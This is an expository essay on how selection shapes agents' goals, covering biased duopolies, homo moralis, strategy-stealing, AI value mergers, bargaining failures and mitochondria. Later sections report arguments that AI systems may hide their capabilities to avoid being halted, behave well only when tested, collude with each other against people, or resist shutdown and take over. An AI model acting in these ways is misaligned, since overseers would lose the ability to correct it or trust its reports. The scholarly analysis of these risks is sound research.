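Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, give general formulas for games like this one. If the firms' biases are t₁ and t₂, firm 1's real profit is

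(12 + 2t₁ − t₂)(12 − t₁ − t₂) / 9

and its most profitable bias is 3 − t₂/4. Against an unbiased rival, that is 3. If the rival then adopts its own best bias, 2.25, firm 1's best bias becomes about 2.44, and the two soon settle at 2.4. Each firm produces 4.8, the price drops to 2.4, and each earns 11.52. With firm 1's profit first in each cell:

| | Firm 2 unbiased | Firm 2 biased by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
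| Firm 1 unbiased | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Firm 1 biased by 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, so the biased type spreads and every firm ends up earning less than when all were unbiased. Heifetz and colleagues prove that a population containing a full range of biases converges to a single positive bias, whatever the starting proportions, as long as more profitable types spread faster. Their proof covers products that are slightly less than perfect substitutes, and the identical products in this example are the limiting case.

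Bias can also make both firms richer. Suppose each unit one firm sells raises the price of the other's product by 0.5, as might happen with printers and ink. Unbiased firms then earn 64 each. The stable bias is about 1.1, and firms with it earn about 66.6 each, because each firm's extra sales help the other.

### Why a small distortion pays

A companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), proved that some distortion of a player's true payoff benefits the player "in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions".

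A very small bias shows why. If firm 1 overvalues each unit by only 0.1, its output rises from 4 to about 4.07. If firm 2 stayed at 4, firm 1's profit would fall by just 0.004, because profit changes very little near its maximum. But firm 2 cuts its output to about 3.97, which raises the price and adds 0.136 to firm 1's profit, about 30 times that loss.

The direct loss from a bias grows faster than the bias itself. With a bias of 3, firm 1 loses 4 directly and gains 6 because firm 2 produces less. With a bias of 6, the loss and the gain cancel, and firm 1's profit is back at 16.

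For any game of this kind, the rate at which a player's payoff changes as its bias grows is the sum of two products:

(effect of its own action on its payoff) × (change in its own action)

(effect of the rival's action on its payoff) × (change in the rival's action)

If a player is already maximizing its payoff, a small change in its own action has no first-order effect on that payoff, so the first product is zero. The second is zero only by coincidence, or when one player doesn't affect the other. In the duopoly, the second product is (−4) × (−1/3), so profit initially rises by 4/3 per unit of bias.

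A family of distortions can run in two directions. For example, a player that puts some weight on its rival's payoff is altruistic if the weight is positive and spiteful if it is negative. The theorem guarantees that some amount of altruism or spite benefits the player, but it doesn't determine which. In the duopoly model, that depends on whether each firm's sales hurt or help the other. If each unit one firm sells lowers the other's price by 0.3, the population settles on mild spite, with a weight of −0.13. If each unit raises the other's price by 0.4, it settles on altruism, with a weight of 0.25.

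The theorem therefore shows that a population won't end up with only payoff maximizers, but not which goals it will end up with. It also assumes that actions vary continuously, as output does. In the tenants' heating game, the extreme setting is better by 1 whatever the other tenant does, so a tenant with a slight fondness for the mild setting still chooses extreme, and the fondness neither helps nor hurts.

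Heifetz and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to delegation. An owner who cares only about profit can often earn more by hiring someone who cares about something else.

### When rivals can't see the goal

The bias in the duopoly helps firm 1 only because firm 2 reacts to it. If firm 2 can't tell what kind of firm it faces, it has to plan for the average firm in the population. One firm's bias then changes only that firm's own output, which lowers its profit. Several teams of economists have proved that payoff maximizers are stable when preferences are completely hidden and individuals meet at random.

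In between, the result weakens gradually. Heifetz and colleagues work out the stable bias when firms fail to see each other's preferences in a fraction ρ of their meetings. With the numbers used here, it is

24(1 − ρ) / (10 − ρ)

This gives 2.4 if firms always see each other's preferences, about 1.26 if they see them half the time, and about 0.26 if they see them one time in ten. It reaches zero only if they never see them. Bias also survives in one worked example where firms always see each other's preferences but with some error, as long as the error has a maximum size. There is no general proof because games with private information usually have many equilibria, and it is unclear which one the players would move to when a small bias appears.

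A rival may not need to know a firm's goal if it can observe the firm's output. Suppose that firm 1 is biased, firm 2 is unbiased, and both start at an output of 4. They then take turns giving their best reply to the other's last output. Firm 1 moves to 5.5, firm 2 to 3.25, and firm 1 to about 5.9, with later moves approaching 6 for firm 1 and 3 for firm 2. The outputs get close to these values if the firms deal with each other for long enough before selection acts on them.

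If a firm could claim a bias just by announcing it, every firm would do so, and their rivals would ignore them. Signals carry information when they are hard to fake. The economist Robert Frank gave the example of blushing after a lie. Somebody who could control such automatic reactions might lie more successfully, but might also react more slowly to a predator. When Heifetz and colleagues added hard-to-fake signals to their model, the stable bias was again nonzero.

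### Mimics and stubborn rivals

The bias of 2.4 is stable only against other amounts of the same bias. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed any preference to appear by mutation. They found that when preferences are visible, only efficient behaviour can survive, meaning behaviour that gives the players the largest possible total payoff. An inefficient population can be invaded by mutants who treat ordinary members as everyone else does but cooperate with each other. Game theorists call this the secret handshake. The proof is for games with a finite number of actions, but the duopoly looks vulnerable in the same way. Mutants who produced 4.8 against ordinary firms and 3 against each other would earn 18 each when two of them met, whereas two ordinary firms earn 11.52 each.

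Impostors can exploit players who use a handshake to recognize each other. In Heller and Mohlin (2019), *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, individuals inherit both a preference and a level of cleverness. Cleverness is costly, but it may let them deceive less clever opponents about what they want and what they are about to do. When deception fails, both sides see each other's preferences. In almost all games, only efficient behaviour can be stable, but the possibility of deception can make even that unstable. Efficient behaviour is stable if the most a player could gain by deviating from it is less than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of extra cleverness divided by the chance that it fools the least clever opponent.

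In the tenants' game, the efficient outcome is for both to choose mild and get 3 each. A tenant who secretly switches to extreme gets 4, a gain of 1. Suppose a cleverer tenant fools a simple one half the time. If being clever lowers the tenant's payoff by 0.6, the loss per successful deception is 1.2, which is more than the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it lowers the payoff by only 0.3, the loss per success is 0.6, and cooperation breaks down. Reducing the loss from being clever can therefore leave the game with no stable outcome.

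All these models assume that players respond sensibly to each other, but doing so also makes players exploitable. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds players who commit to one action regardless of what the opponent wants. Against a firm that always produces 4, a firm with a bias of 3 produces 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would earn without the bias. The firm that always produces 4 earns 10, while a flexible firm would earn 9 against the same opponent.

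Once stubborn players are allowed, preferences that take account of the opponent's payoff are no longer the only stable ones. If thinking also lowers a player's payoff, and the population plays just one game, the paper proves that selection favors the simple rule of always playing the equilibrium action of the original game. The secret handshake, in which a mutant imitates its opponents but cooperates with its own kind, also fails because it needs a more complicated strategy than theirs.

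But a stubborn player needs a separate rule for every game it meets, while a player with a goal can work out what to do in each one. In the paper's simulations of populations that play several games, altruistic or spiteful goals became stable again once the penalty for each extra rule was large enough. A system may therefore do best with a reflex if it faces one fixed situation and with a goal if it faces many. The goal that survives need not be to maximize the system's own payoff.

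### Meeting your own kind

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) still assume that individuals cannot observe each other's preferences, but no longer assume that they meet at random. Relatives, neighbours and people of the same religion deal with each other more than chance would predict, so even a rare type may often meet its own kind. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency. For a very rare type, it is the probability that the next partner is of the same type.

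The goal that survives in their model is a weighted average of two things:

(1 − κ) × (my payoff, given what you do) + κ × (my payoff if you did the same as me)

They call an individual with this goal *homo moralis* and κ its degree of morality. An individual with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as you would want everyone to act. Their main result is that selection favours a κ equal to σ.

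The tenants' game shows why this happens. If everyone chooses extreme, each gets 2. A rare mutant that always chooses mild gets 3 when it meets another mutant and 1 when it meets anyone else, an average of 1 + 2σ. The mutant spreads if σ is above one half, and a tenant whose κ is above one half would choose mild for the same reason.

In the duopoly, firms with this goal each produce 12/(3 + σ). Each earns 16 if they meet at random (σ = 0), about 17.6 if σ is one half, and 18 if they only meet their own kind (σ = 1), which is half the most that two firms can earn together. In the same market, profits fell to 11.52 each when goals were visible, so a forecast must account for both who can see the goals and who meets whom.

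Pure selfishness loses in this model whenever σ is positive and selfish behaviour differs from what *homo moralis* would do. It survives if nobody's payoff depends on what others do, because then the two parts of *homo moralis*'s goal don't conflict.

Wang and Wu also let individuals choose their partners. A set of pairings is stable if no two individuals could both do better by leaving their partners for each other. Selfish types can get stuck in wasteful play with one another. Others can take advantage of types that care only about the total payoff, because these types don't mind how it is divided. If a pair produces 10, such an individual is as content to receive 1 as to receive 9.

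Two kinds of goal avoid both problems when types are visible. One seeks efficient outcomes and, among those, the one with the highest payoff for itself. The other, which Wang and Wu call parochial, values only the total payoff from interactions with its own type. When types are hidden, the first kind can lose, because two such individuals would gain by pairing up but neither can be sure that the other isn't an impostor who will play differently. A parochial individual gets nothing it values from a partner of another type, so the risk of meeting an impostor doesn't stop it from leaving. The parochial type earns at least as much on average as any competing type, even when types are hidden.

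### The strategy-stealing argument

These models make goals part of the competition, but an argument that researchers often use about the long-term future of AI treats the two as separate. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that AI systems with goals unlike ours control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He suggests we might hope that, on average across possible outcomes, at least 99% of the universe's resources will eventually go to things people like.

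Christiano credits the reasoning to Jessica Taylor. Spelled out, it needs these premises:

- Money, computers and territory are useful for almost any long-term goal. Systems with different goals therefore compete for the same things, and differ only in what they eventually do with them.
- Whatever strategy the AI uses to gain resources, people can find it and use it too.
- The strategy gains as much for people as it does for the AI.
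- The competition doesn't change the total, so one side's larger share is another's smaller one.

If we divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, there are 100 equal competitors with the same strategy available. By symmetry, each can expect 1% of the total, so people as a whole can expect 99%. Competition would then leave each goal's expected share where it started.

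The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move at all and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one. Copying a strategy has no downside in these games, but it may have one elsewhere.

### Goals that are expensive to copy

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the argument for some pairs of goals. A system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with happiness can behave identically until the end. But he thinks the argument may fail against systems with "locust-like" values, his term for wanting to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maximizer could do the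 same, but then it couldn't make paperclips from the galaxy it burned.

Faster growth alone isn't enough to make this objection work. Suppose a locust's holdings grow by 10% per period and another system's grow by 9%, because the second spends some of its resources on what it values. The second system's share of their combined holdings would fall from half to 29% after 100 periods and about 1% after 500. But it could match the locust by putting off all its spending until the expansion is over. The locust keeps its advantage only if growing uses up the resources the other system wants to keep, or if the other system loses something by waiting.

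Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locusts from an arms race, which both sides would prefer to avoid. Two countries that want to spend less on weapons can both gain from a treaty, but a locust wants to burn resources, so it gains nothing from agreeing to slow down.

He lists other ways copying might fail. Some systems won't lie or steal, even when it would help them win. A strategy may cause suffering that only one side cares about. People have fragile bodies to protect. A system that doesn't mind if its successors have different values doesn't have to spend effort preventing that. Some values may also be more persuasive than others.

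How much the locusts matter depends partly on whether physics makes a galaxy much easier to defend than to attack. If it does, a slower system can keep whatever it reaches first. A reader who replied to Carlsmith put the chance that defense is much easier at about 80%, and therefore estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's value by around 20%. Carlsmith is less confident about who would have the advantage. He also doubts that competitiveness can be ranked on a single scale, because there may be rock-paper-scissors cycles like those among the lizards and bacteria.

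The duopoly is a simpler counterexample. Suppose firm 2 wants to copy the biased firm 1. If firm 1 sees only output, firm 2 can keep producing 6 until firm 1 gives way. But if firm 1 can also see what firm 2 wants, it knows that firm 2 would rather cut back, so firm 2 can't use the strategy without also adopting firm 1's goal.

If both firms take on the bias, their market shares are equal again, as the strategy-stealing argument predicts. But each earns 28% less than it did when both wanted only profit. Market share doesn't reflect this drop in total earnings, or the fact that systems with different held goals have replaced the original two.

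Part of the argument may still hold if owners can delegate. A profit-seeking owner who hires a visibly biased manager gets the strategic benefit of the bias and keeps the original goal, provided the owner can't overrule the manager during the contest and can collect the profits afterwards. The first condition makes the bias believable to the rival, and the second stops the manager's goal from replacing the owner's. However, a delegate that is hard to overrule during the contest may also be hard to control in other matters.

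### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour AI systems that act against human interests. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He bases the first claim on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three without biological reproduction. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and users adopt some far more than others.

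For the second claim, he gives the example of some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law while others tell theirs only not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy the instruction. Even if some developers build considerate systems, less considerate ones may displace them.

Selection happens wherever Lewontin's three conditions hold, but the conditions don't determine which traits it favours. Dog breeding meets all three and has produced animals that mostly suit people. In Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, Internet Explorer lost to faster and more secure browsers because users preferred them. If people keep deciding which AI systems spread, they can select for obedience in the same way.

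Hendrycks replies that people can only select for what they can see. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions during tests, so the tests selected cars that could pass them, even if those cars polluted more on the road. An AI system may likewise spread because it appears useful, or because it behaves well only when somebody is checking. The impostors in Heller and Mohlin's model pose the same problem, and there, too, the outcome depends on how easy deception is.

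He also uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends to. He says that an AI that leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. Under such a broad definition, it is less surprising that the systems that spread are selfish, and their selfishness tells us little about their goals. The indirect evolutionary approach suggests that they needn't be aiming to spread at all, since a firm that liked selling made more profit than one that wanted profit.

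Even in models where selection favours altruism or morality, it rewards consideration towards whoever a system regularly deals with or whoever is of the same type, which may not include people. Hendrycks warns that the mechanisms behind human cooperation, including kin and group selection, could lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and not with us. Wang and Wu's parochial types fit this description, since they are excellent partners to each other and care nothing for anyone else.

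Hendrycks accepts that considerate systems might be the fittest, or that people might keep control over which systems spread, but he thinks both are unlikely by default. He also says that international coordination could weaken the competition his argument depends on.

Even a system with exactly the right goal may not achieve it, because of a problem called goal subordination. One cause is conflict with other agents, including those the system relies on. In 2010, one US government agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that delegates parts of a task to other AIs could have the same problem, since each may have its own aims, and the parts may not add up to the original task.

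The other cause doesn't require conflict between goals. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, residents who all want some diversity in their neighbourhood can end up in a highly segregated city, because each move changes the surroundings for everyone else. Hendrycks concludes that controlling each AI's goal isn't the same as controlling the system the AIs form together.

One remedy he proposes is a coalition of AI systems, with people involved, that is strong enough to restrain any member that tries to take over. He admits that the coalition would fail if one system became more powerful than all the others combined, and that the result would be catastrophic if the AI systems joined forces against people.

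## Merger by agreement between two agents

The members of a coalition like the one Hendrycks proposes would have to agree on terms. Some writers on AI think that capable agents could go further and combine into a single agent. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of this, but they then have to keep managers and staff working for the new company's interests instead of their own. Two AI systems might escape both problems by building a third and handing over everything they have to it. The new system would maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, which give each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it.

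This kind of deal later became known as a values handshake. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

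The argument for merging is that fighting destroys resources, so some peaceful division is better for both sides. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their goals can carry out that division, so both sides gain by creating one.

### What each side can expect

Suppose A and B want the same 100 units of resources. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the fight destroys 20 units. A can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units, and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is better for both than fighting. Fearon (1995) makes this point about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If both sides lose anything by fighting, both would have done better to agree to the same result without a war, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake.

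The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among the possible divisions. What each side gets if the talks fail is its disagreement payoff, and Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs. If A gets x, the product is

(x − 48)(68 − x)

which is largest at x = 58. A gets 58 and B gets 42, so they share the 20 saved units equally. Alexander's rule of dividing by the chance of victory gives 60 and 40, which both would also prefer to fighting.

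B can improve its terms by making the fight more destructive. If fighting destroyed 60 units, A would expect 24 and B would expect 16, and Nash's solution would give A 54 and B 46.

The deal is better than a fight, but it may leave an agent worse off than if the two had never met. If B held 50 of the units before A arrived, it ends up with 8 fewer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this gap for an AI that doesn't care about people. The AI will concede some resources because it needs what people supply, and some because they could damage it. If it could produce 90% of its maximum output without them, and they could destroy a further 5% in a conflict, the most it would concede is 15% of the resources. If people need 20% to be as well off as they were before AI, the AI would not accept any agreement that gives them that much.

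### One agent with two goals

The economist John Harsanyi proved the theorem behind the weighted sum, known as his aggregation theorem, in a 1955 paper. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) describes how he adapted the then-new theory of decisions under risk, in that paper and one from 1953, to the question of what is good for a society. Suppose every individual, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that they agree on the probabilities, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever every individual does. The group must then be maximizing a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

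A graph that plots every available policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other, shows why. An agent can choose between any two policies by tossing a biased coin, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the shape formed by all the points has no dents. A policy is Pareto-optimal if neither side could do better without the other doing worse, so it lies on the shape's outer edge. A straight line can touch the shape at that point without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights on the two utilities.

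The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a weight means little by itself because utility has no natural unit. If someone multiplies all of A's utilities by ten, A's weight relative to B's must fall to a tenth of its previous value to leave the decisions unchanged. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses a related objection, that these utilities may not measure well-being and so the theorem may not support utilitarianism. This matters less for a merger, because the two agents only need utilities that describe what they would choose, and they can bargain over the weights.

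The weights a merged agent gives to A's and B's goals need not match the shares of resources those goals receive. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and each additional unit is worth as much to either goal as the last. With weights of 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, the merged agent gives all 100 units to A's goal, because each unit adds 0.58 to its utility there and 0.42 if it goes to B's. With equal weights, it has no reason to prefer any division to another. If each goal benefits less from each additional unit, the merged agent divides the units between them. For example, if the utility of each goal is the square root of the units it receives, weights of 0.54 and 0.46 produce a split of about 58 and 42.

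Merging can also be better than dividing the resources in half. Suppose 50 units of resources can each make two paperclips or one thumbtack, and another 50 can each make one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each kind, each makes 75 of its product. A merged AI that gives each goal more than a third of the weight would use the first kind for paperclips and the second for thumbtacks, making 100 of each. Two separate AIs could reach the same result by trading, but they would have to negotiate and enforce the trade.

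A and B could also draw lots, so that the new agent serves only A with probability 0.58 and only B otherwise. They would have to draw them before building the agent, because an agent that maximizes a weighted sum never strictly prefers a lottery to the best of its possible results. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this feature of Harsanyi's theory in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. Under equal weights, tossing a coin is as good as giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

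One reply is to count "gets it after a fair toss" and "gets it by favouritism" as different outcomes. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that something like this is necessary, but says it isn't obvious how to redescribe the outcomes without creating contradictions. It instead considers letting individuals depart from expected utility theory. If each person values a half chance of the prize at more than half the value of the prize, the two half chances together are worth more than one certain prize, so even a planner who only adds up the values of people's prospects will toss the coin.

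### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that both sides agree on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens when they don't. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

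If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each is 90% sure of getting a cake worth 30, and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights can give them both an expected 27. Dai's original proposal also averages the two agents' beliefs, but this doesn't help because the robot sees the colour before cutting the cake, and with equal weights it still cuts it in half.

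Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal joint policy evaluates each side's prospects using that side's own beliefs, and changes the weights as evidence comes in. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), contains a version of the same theorem. After each observation, the policy multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side had given to what happened. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, A gives rain a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1. If it rains,

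A's weight : B's weight = 0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.9 : 0.1

If A and B repeat their predictions for the next two days and it rains on both, A's weight rises to 0.9986, and the merged agent then serves A almost exclusively. This is close to domination, but B agreed to it in advance because B expected its own weight to rise.

A smaller disagreement may have no effect on what the agent does. In the cake example, the robot gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above two thirds. If she had been 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, her weight would have risen to 0.6 when the cake turned out to be red, and the robot would still have cut it in half.

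Given their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each prefer the shifting weights, but those beliefs can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, each averages 15 from the bet, less than the 20 they would get from always sharing. The theorem also assumes that each knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. Critch and Russell point out that the loser must still be willing to honour the contract after the bet is settled.

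### Why agreements fail

Fearon asks why rational leaders fight wasteful wars instead of reaching a settlement that both would prefer. He identifies three possible obstacles: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Private information can make both sides too optimistic. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chance of winning at 0.6. A then expects 64 units from fighting and B expects 48. Satisfying both would take 112 units, but there are only 100.

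Talking may not solve this, because each side gains by exaggerating. In the original example, if B can persuade A that they are equally matched, Nash's solution becomes 50 and 50, and B gains 8 units. A knows this, so it has reason to ignore B's claims. Fearon cites the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that fully rational agents who started from the same beliefs can't knowingly "agree to disagree" about a probability. On this view, if they do disagree, one of them must know something that the other doesn't. Critch and Russell's agents did not start from the same beliefs, so the result doesn't cover them.

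A commitment problem can cause a fight even when nothing is hidden. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 by next year. A fight next year would be worth 72 to A and 8 to B, so the bargain then would be 82 and 18. A would promise B 42 units permanently now, but next year A could do better by reopening the deal. B can expect 32 units by fighting now and only 18 by waiting, so it fights. Because A couldn't bind itself to the deal, A gets 48 on average instead of 58, and B gets 32 instead of 42. Fearon argues that this commitment problem causes preventive wars, and that a shift in power alone isn't enough to explain them.

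Mohseni shows how the two problems can combine. In the model, people can halt the development of an AI before it becomes too powerful to bargain with. Every highly capable AI hides its capability if three conditions hold: people would halt any such AI they recognized, such AIs are not too common, and an AI loses little by hiding compared with what it gains from the chance to continue. Tests of capability then give no warning. Even an AI that shares people's goals hides its capability, as long as it values continuing, so an AI that does this isn't necessarily hostile. A binding promise about the later division would remove the need for a wasteful halt, but people have to obtain it early, because if they wait, they have to negotiate the promise itself with a stronger AI.

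In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein also expects both obstacles to be especially common between people and AI, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes less convincing as a cause of war. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, but one side can usually compensate the other with something else, or they can take turns or draw lots. Suppose they draw lots for a prize worth 100, and A has a 60% chance of winning. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. If a fight with the same odds would reduce the prize's value to 80, fighting is worth only 48 to A and 32 to B, so both prefer the draw. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still expect 32 by fighting. Indivisibility therefore becomes another commitment problem unless something holds B to the result.

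### When agents can read each other's code

Software agents might inspect each other, which could change all three obstacles. Game theorists study an extreme case in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

In the tenants' heating game, the only equilibrium is for both to choose extreme, which gives each a payoff of 2. Suppose instead that each tenant submits CliqueBot, a program that chooses mild if the other program is identical to itself and extreme otherwise. Both programs then choose mild, and each tenant gets 3. If one tenant submits a different program, CliqueBot chooses extreme and that tenant gets at most 2, so neither gains by changing.

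CliqueBot would not cooperate with a program that differed from it by one comma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a less strict program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum is large enough, even though each must first find a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a short proof of mutual cooperation existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the claim that they cooperate would be true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this "if" statement can also prove the claim itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that there is a proof short enough for both programs to find.

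Duclaux and colleagues also studied players who get only partial information about each other, as when someone can question an AI system but can't see inside it. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much replicator dynamics selected. However, transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium even when they can read each other's code.

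Reading an agent's code removes only some of the private information, because it can show what the agent would do in a fight, including whether it is bluffing about its willingness to fight, but not how many machines it controls elsewhere. It helps more with commitment, because an agent can check that the other's code will make it keep a promise and doesn't have to trust it, as long as nobody can change the code later. If code can also bind the loser of a lottery to accept the result, indivisible stakes should rarely prevent agreement.

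Practical results have been less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which analysing the opponent was so unreliable that the top finishers did not attempt it. Those programs were short and written by people, whereas today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how countries might reassure each other about powerful AI, says that proving to a rival that an AI system has certain properties would require solving several open technical problems.

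Inspection can also be dangerous for the side that allows it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a puzzle from the economist Kenneth Arrow about selling information. A buyer wants to examine the information before paying, but after examining it no longer needs to pay. Similarly, an agent that shows its code to a rival may reveal where to attack. It would want the rival to promise not to use what it learns, which raises the commitment problem again.

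*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents built on language models could make commitments based on their values instead of revealing their code, but leaves open how to stop agents from lying about their values. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) assumes that enforcement already exists. Its learning agents each propose an action and then decide whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the environment makes them carry it out. This setup can be used to study what agents would do with reliable commitments, but it doesn't show how two real rivals could make their commitments reliable.

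### Building the new agent together

Dai's proposal avoids some of these difficulties because neither side has to verify the other's code. They only need to check the new agent while they build it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Merging would also solve the problem of A's rising power, because once the new agent has everything, no separate A remains to reopen the deal next year. B would insist on merging now, and A would accept, since A gets 58 from the merger and only 48 if B attacks.

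But checking the new agent doesn't prove that the old ones have handed over everything. If A secretly keeps some of its machines and a copy of itself, it can collect its share of the merger and then attack. B still has to inspect A to rule that out.

Writing the new agent's program together doesn't prove that the goals the two agents put into it are the ones they started with. Visible preferences can help an agent in a negotiation, as they helped the firm whose manager liked selling. Suppose that before the talks A modifies itself to truly enjoy fighting, by an amount worth 10 units. Its disagreement payoff rises from 48 to 58, and Nash's solution gives it 63 instead of 58. If B does the same, its disagreement payoff rises to 42. The two disagreement payoffs then add up to 100, so neither side can gain from peace. Each side could demand evidence of what the other originally wanted, but that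 is harder to check than a program they write together.

Adding the two agents' utility functions also requires each agent to have one. A neural network may pursue goals competently without containing a utility function that someone could copy out. Companies can merge fairly easily because shareholders on both sides want money, and agents with similarly simple goals may find partners more easily than those whose goals nobody can write down. If merging is a large advantage, the others are under pressure to simplify their goals.

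*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes a similar pressure on safety measures. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, because the merged agent would have to either accept human control or reject it. Developers who keep their AI under control might therefore keep it out of profitable mergers. The essay also argues that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people shouldn't count on such laws to protect them too.

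Dai suggests that if agents can't build a joint successor, each could modify itself to pursue the combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. When there are many agents, one outside the merger may be able to do this. But each merger leaves fewer outsiders, and when only two groups remain, there is no third party to verify the changes they make.

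## Merger without agreement: cells, chimeras and mixed sorting arrays

Dai's two AI systems would merge only after agreeing on terms, but the ancestors of plant and animal cells merged without any agreement. More than a billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another single-celled organism, an arrangement called endosymbiosis. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy.

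### How mitochondria lost their independence

Mitochondria still have some DNA of their own, but in humans it encodes only 13 of the more than a thousand kinds of protein they use. Genes in the nucleus encode the rest, and the cell sends those proteins to the mitochondria.

Many of those genes came from the original bacterium. When a mitochondrion breaks up, pieces of its DNA can end up in the nucleus. If a gene works there and its protein can get back to the mitochondria, their own copy becomes redundant, and mutations eventually destroy it. Each loss makes the mitochondria less able to live alone. Genes rarely move the other way, partly because a cell can survive if one of its many mitochondria bursts, but not if its only nucleus does.

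A transfer also changes what makes a gene successful. A gene in a free-living bacterium spreads if the bacterium divides quickly, but the same gene in the nucleus normally spreads only if the whole organism reproduces.

The genes left in the mitochondria could still harm the organism. Suppose a mutation makes mitochondria multiply so fast that they take over every cell they enter, but the organism then has 20% fewer offspring. If offspring inherited mitochondria from both parents, a carrier would have 1.6 offspring instead of 2, and all of them would carry the mutation even if the other parent did not. While the mutation was rare, the number of carriers would grow by 60% each generation. In most animals and plants, however, only mothers pass on mitochondria. Female carriers then pass the mutation to all 1.6 of their offspring and male carriers pass it to none, an average of 0.8 per carrier,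 so the number of carriers shrinks by 20% each generation.

Most genes are in the nucleus and the rest are inherited through mothers, so what helps the organism reproduce usually helps both the host cell and its mitochondria. "Merger" is therefore a fair label, although we can't confirm it by switching one system off, because neither survives without the other.

### Male sterility in plants

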